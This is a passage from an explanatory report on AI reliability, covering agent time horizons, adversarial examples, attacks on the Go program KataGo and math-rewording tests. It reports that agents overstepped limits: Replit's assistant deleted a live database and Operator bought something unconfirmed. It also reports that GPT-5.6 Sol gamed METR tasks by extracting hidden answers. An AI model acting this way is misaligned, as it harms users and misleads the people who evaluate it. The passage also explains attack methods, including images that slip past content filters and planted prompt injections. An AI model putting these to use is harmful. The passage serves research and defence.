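- *Robustness* is whether performance holds up when a tool times out, a database returns its columns in a different order or a user rephrases the request.
- *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its actual success.
- *Safety* is how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, and how much harm results.

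Twelve metrics cover these dimensions. To measure consistency of outcomes, the researchers run each task several times, calculate the agent's success rate p on each task, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. GPT-5 would score at least two-thirds for consistency on METR's tasks of around two hours, because about two-thirds of them had the same result every time.

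Rabanser and colleagues evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that 24 months of releases had brought large gains in capability but only small gains in reliability. Consistency and predictability needed the most improvement. They also cited incidents that would be serious even for an agent with a high average score. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

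Flat reliability scores are compatible with far fewer failures, because the researchers deliberately made their metrics independent of accuracy. An agent that fails every task has perfect consistency of outcomes. If a better model passes half its attempts at a task that earlier models always failed, consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0, though most users would call this progress. The overall score is also lower when an agent reaches the right answer by different routes, which matters to an auditor but perhaps not to anyone else. The evidence on predictability is harder to dismiss, since an agent that misjudges its own chances of success leaves the user to find the failures. The models tested were all released before autumn 2026.

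### How fast the horizons have grown

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days for the whole period. More recent growth has been faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

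METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20 and adds tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon, the length of task that models can finish, doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about 3.3 times if it doubled every seven months.

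Even people close to the measurements have underestimated AI progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding 40 hours, roughly a work week. By March, Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the forecast was much too conservative.

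The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks were long enough to challenge it. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate from about 12 hours to about 7, though Anthropic said it had not trained on them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed how METR times its human experts and found that a plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but never changed the doubling time by more than 10%. The doubling time stays the same if every horizon is too long by the same factor. But an error that grew with task length would change it, and ErnestScribbler could not rule one out, since METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger experts.

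Cheating has become another source of uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. On another, its intermediate submissions included code that would reveal the hidden tests. The 50% horizon was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, its normal rule, and over 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

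The 11.3-hour figure comes closest to measuring what users care about, since someone who wants a program written gets nothing from an agent that finds the answer key. It may understate what the model can do, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to complete the task honestly. The compounding argument doesn't account for cheating, a kind of failure in which the agent carries out every step competently but pursues a high score instead of the intended result.

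Even the lowest estimate for Sol is about five times the figure for GPT-5, which came out less than a year earlier. Agents fail less often than they did on tasks of any given length, so the unreliability that skeptics complained about now shows up on longer tasks. GPT-5 failed about half the time on two-hour programming tasks. The best agents now reach that failure rate on tasks of about a week, if the tasks have results that a program can check.

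### Tasks that need judgment

That last condition matters because of how developers train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that led to good scores. This works well in programming and mathematics, where software can check thousands of attempts. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

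METR's November update included tasks of this sort. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

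These results are improving too. METR rated the designs of a year ago "clearly below the bar", and Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the report that none of the designs was useful, or with Faisal's statement that no model cleared the bar. Perhaps a design can be nearly good enough without anyone wanting to use it. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. Judgment has no equivalent of a doubling time, and one should be wary of assuming that it improves as fast as programming.

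Judgment also matters in ordinary programming, because a colleague may send back code that passes every test. In earlier research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people assessed the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The report also covers how agents performed on tasks from OpenAI's own researchers. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

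By then, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor in the research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this does not mean 3.1 times as much research. Many of those hours may have gone into attempts that failed or that a person had to redirect.

OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's account of OpenAI's figures, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Results varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

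Success rates are hard to compare over time because OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents. If they delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the progress. But the September figures may overstate success, because an AI system classified the outcomes and left out the uncertain ones, some of which may have been unnoticed failures.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to attack forecasts based on METR's chart. He compared horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google with those that METR's trend would imply for the same models, given their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80% success, the implied horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on September 1, the implied 80% horizon was 26.7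 hours. That was 133 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google, which works out to about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

The larger ratios are less informative because they compare one model's benchmark results with another model's work. But a 33-fold gap is still large, and it is evidence against reading METR's chart as a measure of how much of a job AI can take over, which METR has also warned against. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and need no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, and someone who knows the project might need much less time. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, which is more than the roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude in a 33-fold gap.

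Naam also argued that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. But OpenAI's September report found that success rates generally rose from January to July on tasks of several lengths, so the dispute is about how fast agents are improving at real work.

Naam lists several objections from critics, including that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in his data and that some of the tasks were impossible. Impossible tasks could matter a lot at an 80% threshold. If nobody could complete 15% of requests, perhaps because a file is missing, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a curve like GPT-5's, this alone would cut the 80% horizon to less than a fifth of what it would be if every task were possible.

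OpenAI's internal figures, if they all count success in the same way, show its agents succeeding on 80% of tasks that take about 12 minutes and 46% of tasks about 15 times as long. Their success rate falls more slowly with task length than GPT-5's did on METR's tasks, but it starts lower. A 12-minute task leaves little time for small errors to accumulate, so missing context, unclear requests and work the model cannot do are more plausible explanations for failures at that length.

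## Can small deliberate changes still fool neural networks?

Small deliberate changes to a picture still fool neural networks, including commercial models that researchers tested in 2026. Training networks to resist these changes helps a lot, but even on a small, much-studied image test, the best networks get about a quarter of the altered pictures wrong.

A computer stores a color picture as numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue in each pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If a network labels a picture x correctly, an adversarial example is a picture x + δ that it labels wrongly, where δ changes each number by at most a small limit ε and leaves the correct label the same. Researchers often set ε to 8/255, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A fixed limit lets researchers compare networks, but it excludes the defaced stop signs that Marcus mentioned,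 because defacing a sign changes some pixels a lot.

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network labels correctly. *Robust accuracy* is the share it still labels correctly after a tester applies the most damaging change they can find within the limit.

### How tiny changes add up

Chollet's example of a panda that a network labeled a gibbon came from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They computed the change with a formula they called the fast gradient sign method:

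δ = ε × sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

J measures how wrong the network's output is, given the strengths of its connections θ, the picture x and the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows how slightly increasing each number in the picture would change J. The formula uses only the sign of each effect, so it moves every number by the same amount, ε, in the direction that makes the output worse.

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a positive total means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon", every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture scores +5. If ε is 0.01, the most damaging change lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001. In a picture made of 100 numbers, the total drop would be a harmless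 0.01. But a 224-by-224-pixel color picture contains 150,528 numbers, so the score drops by about 15, to −10, and the classifier's answer changes from "panda" to "gibbon".

In general, the score shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score, because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. In this example, it would typically shift the score by about 0.04.

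Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect on a linear classifier trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s, raising its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They used a much larger ε of 0.25, but people can still read the altered digits easily.

### Too linear, or too good at finding patterns?

Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same thing to happen, because engineers build them largely from nearly linear parts, which are easy to train. As evidence, they pointed to the success of a formula that treats the network as linear, which fooled one of their digit-reading networks 89.4% of the time.

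*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested an assumption behind this theory. Many networks divide the space of possible pictures into regions within which the output is exactly linear. The theory implies that a picture and its altered version should lie in the same region, but they lay in different regions, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This counts against the strict version of the theory, though a looser version may survive because a path made of many short segments can still be nearly straight.

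Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a different explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They defined a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive even after the worst allowed change to each picture. Some useful features are not robust. People can't see them, but networks learn them because ordinary training rewards a network for using anything that predicts the label.

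The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as dogs, frogs and ships. The researchers slightly altered each training picture until an ordinary network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the picture as that class. To a person, the new set looked mislabeled, with some dogs labeled as cats, for example. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

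The new network got 63.3% right when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random. It still got 43.7% right when they had always replaced a given class with the same wrong one, so that everything a person could see pointed to the wrong answer. Guessing would get 10%, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about what dogs and cats look like.

Under this theory, an example made to fool one network often fools others because separately trained networks tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabeled pictures and found that the designs that learned the most from them were also the easiest to fool with examples made for another network.

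Fragile features do not explain all adversarial examples, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged. Other researchers have built some that contain no such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular trained network.

The mislabeling experiment suggests that networks are easy to fool partly because they learn patterns that hold in new photographs but not in photographs altered to break those patterns. This is almost the opposite of Marcus's explanation, which was that networks extrapolate badly beyond their training data. The patterns would also hold in more ordinary photographs, so there is little reason to expect that training on more of them would fix the problem, though changing what the training rewards might.

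### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this change as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average, over training pictures, of [max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y)]

This method, adversarial training, repeats two steps:

1. For each training picture, search for the change δ within the limit that makes the error J as large as possible. The researchers did this with several small gradient-sign steps, and brought the picture back inside the limit whenever a step took it outside.
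2. Adjust the connections θ to reduce the error on the altered pictures.

If the error were small for every allowed change, no allowed change could fool the network. In practice, the search only approximates the maximum error, so a network that withstands one search might still be fooled by a better one.

On CIFAR-10, this training gave a network 45.8% accuracy under the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues tried. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Very small networks trained this way learned nothing useful and gave every picture the same label.

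Many other defenses only made it harder to compute a damaging change, without making the network much more robust. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *RobustBench*, therefore exclude several kinds of defense that tend to have this fault, and run the same four attacks on every network. The table shows the most robust CIFAR-10 network in their collection from each year, with ε at 8/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
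|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Best of 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| Best of 2022 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, robust accuracy rose from about 29% in 2019 to 60% for the best entry, with changes limited to 4/255. The limitation is therefore *reduced* for networks with adversarial training but looks *unchanged* for those without it, since the attacks fool them on every picture.

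Progress on CIFAR-10 seems to have slowed, or researchers may have moved on to other problems. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the leaderboard when its newest CIFAR-10 entries were from 2024. It reports a best robust accuracy of 75.28%, but RobustBench's own table lists the same network at 73.10%.

The most robust network makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures as the best ordinary networks, which get 99.5% of them right. The table shows a gap of only about one point in clean accuracy because the ordinary network in its first row is far from the best available. Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, and found that the robust networks' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. One would expect such a loss if fragile features are useful, since adversarial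 training stops a network from relying on them.

### How far scaling could close the gap

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the network in the last row of the table. To estimate how much further scaling could raise robust accuracy, they trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures and fitted curves to the results. The curves predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time, whereas their best network used a little over 10^21 operations.

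People may not score above 90% either, so a plateau there may not show a limit in the networks' ability. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered pictures that their best network had got wrong, and they got many of them wrong too. If people would label all the other test pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%. In 727 of the pictures, the alteration had hidden the original object or made it look like something else, so the original label was arguably no longer correct. Without those pictures, the network scores 79% and people score 96%, a gap of about 17 points, which is about the same as when the pictures are included.

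The study used only three testers, all from the same team, and extrapolating a curve across nine orders of magnitude is risky. It is still good evidence for the skeptics' claim that scaling alone won't fix this weakness, at least with the methods of 2024. It does little to show that robustness has a ceiling below human level, partly because better methods can shift the curve. Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less computing power.

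### Language models that take pictures

A vision-language model joins a language model to a vision encoder, a network that converts pictures into a form the language model can use. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model of this type, in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*. The model averaged 54.6% accuracy on questions about pictures, and a strong attack by someone with full access to the model reduced that to zero.

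Applying adversarial training directly to this model failed. Clean accuracy fell to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strong attack stayed at zero. The method worked when the model started with a vision encoder already adversarially trained on a huge collection of pictures and captions. That model answered 49.4% of questions correctly on clean pictures and 30.2% under attack. The remedy from image recognition thus carries over, but it must begin with the part of the system that processes the picture.

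Commercial models are harder to attack because outsiders can't inspect their inner workings, but attacks on them still often succeed. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten of these models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, which newer models have since replaced. They tried to make each model respond as if a picture showed a different scene of their choosing. They succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, and between 77% and 82% of the time on each of the three models named here. Having a model reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attack, and sometimes made it more effective.

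An earlier attack had succeeded only 36.2% of the time on the same ten models, so the whole difference came from the attack. A low success rate may therefore only mean that nobody has found a better attack yet, and developers who report a low rate should also report how hard the testers tried.

*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes another altered photograph of a panda, which models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all described as a dog. The paper presents the example as an illustration, so it does not show how often this happens.

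Attackers can still redirect an agent by planting text in a web page or email, which the agent reads in the same sequence of tokens as its user's instructions. These attacks are harder to measure than attacks on images because text has no natural equivalent of ε, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image. Testers therefore have no agreed set of changes to search, and a success rate applies only to the attacks they tried.

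### Average case and worst case

Clean accuracy measures a network's average performance on typical pictures, while robust accuracy measures its worst-case performance, when a tester looks for the most harmful change to each picture. The two can differ greatly. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the table correctly classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures and 73.46% of pictures with common defects such as fog, but none under attack.

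A network can withstand random noise much better than deliberate changes because an attacker needs to find only one change that works. Suppose one in a million of the allowed changes to a picture would fool the network. Random noise would almost never produce one of these changes, but someone who can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel might find one in seconds.

Adversarial training, which prepares a network for worst-case changes to its input, doesn't guarantee good performance in typical conditions. When Croce and colleagues tested four networks on pictures with heavy fog, the one with ordinary training got 74.4% right and the three with adversarial training got between 22% and 39%. But adversarial training did help on average across all the common defects they tested.

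Hallucination rates and time horizons mostly measure average-case performance, so improvements in them are weak evidence of how well a model will hold up against an opponent. Even Go programs that play far better than any human have lost to opponents who looked for their weaknesses. Such weaknesses matter more when people have a reason to look for them. Few people gain from making a photo app mistake a panda for a dog, but many want to get forbidden pictures past content filters. Nie and colleagues found that their altered images could do that.

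## Does a superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat show a capability ceiling?

A weakness that amateurs can exploit does not show that a Go program has reached a capability ceiling. KataGo, the best-known example, kept getting stronger on average while its weakness remained. But the case shows that high average strength is weak evidence that a system is safe from attack.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty.

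### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's neural network takes in a board position and mainly outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The network learns by self-play, in which KataGo plays huge numbers of games against itself. Training pushes the win estimate toward the actual results of these games.

KataGo combines the network with tree search, which explores possible continuations of the game one position at a time. Starting from the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move c that has the highest value of

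V(c) + α × P(c) × √(N − 1) / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average win estimate over the positions explored so far after move c, and P(c) is the probability the network gives to that move. N is the number of positions explored from this point, n(c) is the number that follow c, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search picks the move that looks worst for KataGo, again with a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages, which completes one visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo picks a move, favoring those it explored most.

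Suppose α is 1 and N is 101. A move with an average win estimate of 0.6, a probability of 0.5 and 60 explored positions scores 0.6 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.68. Another move with an estimate of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, but only 5 explored positions, scores 0.5 + 0.3 × 10/6, or 1.0, so the search tries it next.

Search can correct the network's errors, but it uses the same network to evaluate every unfinished position it reaches. If the network evaluates a doomed group as safe, it will make the same error in most of the positions searched until the search reaches the capture.

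"Superhuman" here refers to Elo ratings, which place players on a single scale based on their game results. A player rated d points above an opponent should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the best KataGo network of the time rated about 2,738 without search, the level of a weak professional. With 512 visits per move it rated about 4,500, compared with 3,845 for the top human. By the formula, KataGo with that much search should win about 98% of games against that player.

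The estimate links several matches between programs, starting with a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. It also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

### A trap that a beginner could avoid

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal connections. The method had three main parts:

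1. The adversary started with a random network, played against KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. It therefore learned to exploit KataGo instead of imitating it.
2. In its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
3. Its first opponent was an early, weak version of KataGo without search. Each time the adversary won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger version or one with more search.

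The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass when passing would end the game in a loss. This worked almost only when KataGo played without search. The researchers blocked it with a hand-written rule and trained a new adversary, which found a much more serious weakness.

In a typical game, the adversary played poor moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was over 90% before move 10. At about move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of stones that looked dead. KataGo surrounded them with stones that joined up into a loop. From move 74, the adversary slowly encircled the loop. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. It played elsewhere and lost the whole loop. In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often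 until one move before.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the network evaluates a group by passing information from stone to stone. In a loop, the information may return undetected to where it started, so the network counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found evidence that the loop itself causes the error. When they changed the color of a single stone to break a loop, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position very differently, although the change hardly affected the real state of the game.

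The table shows how often the adversary won against KataGo with different amounts of search. The adversary itself always used 600 visits.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, though ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But the adversary learned to set traps in which the capture came more moves later, which made it harder for the search to reach. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion.

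The adversary is bad at Go. It lost to a novice on the research team, and when the public could play it online, it ranked at about a beginner's level. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and novices beat the adversary, so strength is not transitive here. KataGo's Elo rating does not predict its losses to the adversary.

Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. The Financial Times described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking, which is expert by most people's standards but no match for KataGo in normal play. Playing without computer help, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

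### Three attempts to close the hole

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By the following May, the original adversary won none of its 400 games against an updated network that used search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 visits.

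Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others on later KataGo networks. For one of the others, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

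The other defense used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network like KataGo's. The layers of a convolutional network mostly combine information from neighboring points, so KataGo may have learned a local way of judging groups that fails on large loops. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board directly. The researchers trained one by self-play, and it won two out of three games against professionals.

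The table shows how often newly trained attacks beat each defended program. Dashes mark combinations for which Tseng and colleagues gave no exact figure.

| Defense | New attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| Attack positions, December 2023 network | Loop | – | 65% | 27% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 network | Larger loop | – | 75% | 56% |
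| Nine rounds | Loop, from the ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Loop, from a separate adversary | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Loop | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives up two stones unnecessarily and then needs to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids this, so the adversary can rescue a group that had looked dead. All the other attacks use loops of stones. Each attack on a convolutional network took between 5% and 26% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

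The defenses did make KataGo harder to beat. The May 2024 network lost 56% of games with 65,536 visits, while the 2022 network had lost 72% with 10 million. Although KataGo now handles the original attack, it still loses to variants of it. These variants look much alike to a person, and someone who knows how to stop one can almost certainly stop them all. Pelrine could also carry out several by hand, and needed only three tries to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits with the larger loop.

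The transformer also failed, so convolutional networks are probably not the only cause. On a small board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning a position that Black should win. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn to judge loops.

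A network that combines convolutional and transformer layers has done better against the known attack. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that the average probability of a successful loop attack fell from 70.44% to 23.91% with this design, but it leaves designing other attacks to future work. KataGo's own defense had looked even better until someone trained a new adversary against it.

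The newest KataGo network in these experiments is from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for the networks of late 2026.

### The argument for a ceiling

A skeptic could use these results to argue for a capability ceiling:

1. KataGo's errors with loops show that it lacks an understanding of when a group is safe.
2. A program that lacks this understanding cannot perform above a certain level, however much its developers scale it.
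3. KataGo's performance therefore has a ceiling, and other systems built by similar methods probably have one too.

Good evidence supports the first premise, at least if understanding means having a rule that works in unfamiliar cases. KataGo trained on many examples of loops and learned to handle those, but small changes still defeated it. This fits Marcus's diagnosis that networks extrapolate badly, but it does not show that networks cannot learn the rule. The adversary has a much smaller network of the same general type, and in games that it won, its estimates of who was winning were less confident and changed more gradually than KataGo's.

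The second premise is false if "perform" refers to average strength. Tseng and colleagues found that the May 2024 network was slightly stronger than the one from December 2023, although both had the weakness. As they trained the transformer, it became both stronger and more vulnerable to the loop attack. A very early KataGo network was harder to exploit in some ways, apparently because it made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of those moves happened to save the group under attack.

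These Elo ratings come mostly from games between programs with the same blind spot. If no opponent ever attacks a loop, the ratings can rise without the programs getting better at handling loops. But programs of this kind also beat professionals who play normally, so their strength is not just an artifact of weak opponents.

A ceiling is more plausible for worst-case performance. An opponent who knows the weakness can win many games, and neither greater average strength nor a practical amount of search has fixed it. That supports the skeptics' more modest claim that scaling alone will not be enough. A ceiling would require that no amount of scaling could fix the weakness, and the experiments were too small to show that. Over the nine rounds, KataGo's own additional training took 282 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics chip working for a day), about 1% of what the original network had needed.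 Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, so more efficient ways to find attacks would allow much broader training.

Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that with far more training against attacks, exploiting KataGo would take too much computation to be practical. Another option is to train a program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. If that worked, the ceiling would apply to self-play as KataGo's developers have used it, but not to deep learning in general.

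### Average strength as evidence of safety

How much the weakness matters depends on how often opponents exploit it. Suppose a program wins 99% of ordinary games but only 3% of games against opponents who use the loop attack. If one game in 1,000 involves the attack, the program wins 98.9% overall, and its users may never notice a problem. If half of its opponents learn and use the attack, it wins 51%.

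KataGo remains useful because most people who consult it are not trying to beat it. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) treats its evaluations as the correct answers when checking commentary on Go games, and *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses it to analyze how tense a position is.

A claim that a system is safe because it makes better decisions than people on average leaves out the cases an attacker would choose. Tseng and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, which they called human robustness. A system meets it if an observer who knew in advance where the system would go wrong could not consistently get much better results by handing those decisions to an ordinarily skilled person. KataGo does not meet this standard, because even an amateur in KataGo's place would capture the stones inside the loop in time.

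Years without a known failure are also weak evidence of safety. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before them. Their adversary needed about a million games to find the loop attack. Keeping a network secret offers only limited protection. The adversary trained on KataGo also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, another superhuman program, which it had never practiced against. People using the method by hand have beaten several other programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

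The Financial Times reported that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness, but the experiments tested only Go programs. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that these might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be one of the easier places to achieve robustness, because the programs are so strong and an opponent has so few legal moves. Either way, the win rates don't apply to other systems. A developer who wants to claim that a system can withstand attack has to let someone train new attacks against the version people will use, because a nearly perfect record against old attacks, like KataGo's, doesn't show that a system can withstand new ones.

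## Does rewording a problem still change the answer?

Rewording a school arithmetic problem now rarely affects whether the best models solve it, but changing the setting of a competition problem has lowered even strong models' accuracy. Researchers have barely retested arithmetic in unusual number bases, one of the best-known failures of 2023.

The table shows four ways to change this problem: "Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left?" The answer to the original problem is 48 − 9 = 39.

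| Change | New version | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Omar buys 4 boxes of 12 crayons and gives 9 crayons to his cousin. How many crayons does he have left? | 39 |
| Numbers | Maya buys 7 boxes of 36 pencils and gives 85 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 167 |
| Word order or format | QUESTION: How many pencils does Maya have left if she gives her brother 9 after buying 4 boxes of 12? | 39 |
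| Irrelevant fact | Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils. Five of the pencils are slightly shorter than the rest. She gives 9 pencils to her brother. How many pencils does she have left? | 39 |

The method is always to multiply and then subtract. New names, numbers or word order shouldn't matter to anyone who knows that method, though bigger numbers make a slip more likely. The irrelevant fact is different because the solver has to notice that it doesn't matter. A model that subtracts the five short pencils gets 34.

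### GSM-Symbolic and the small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, mostly at Apple, tested such changes on 25 models. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 school math problems, and replaced the names and numbers with blanks. They filled in the blanks 50 different ways to make 5,000 new questions. In another version of the test, they added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't.

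| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
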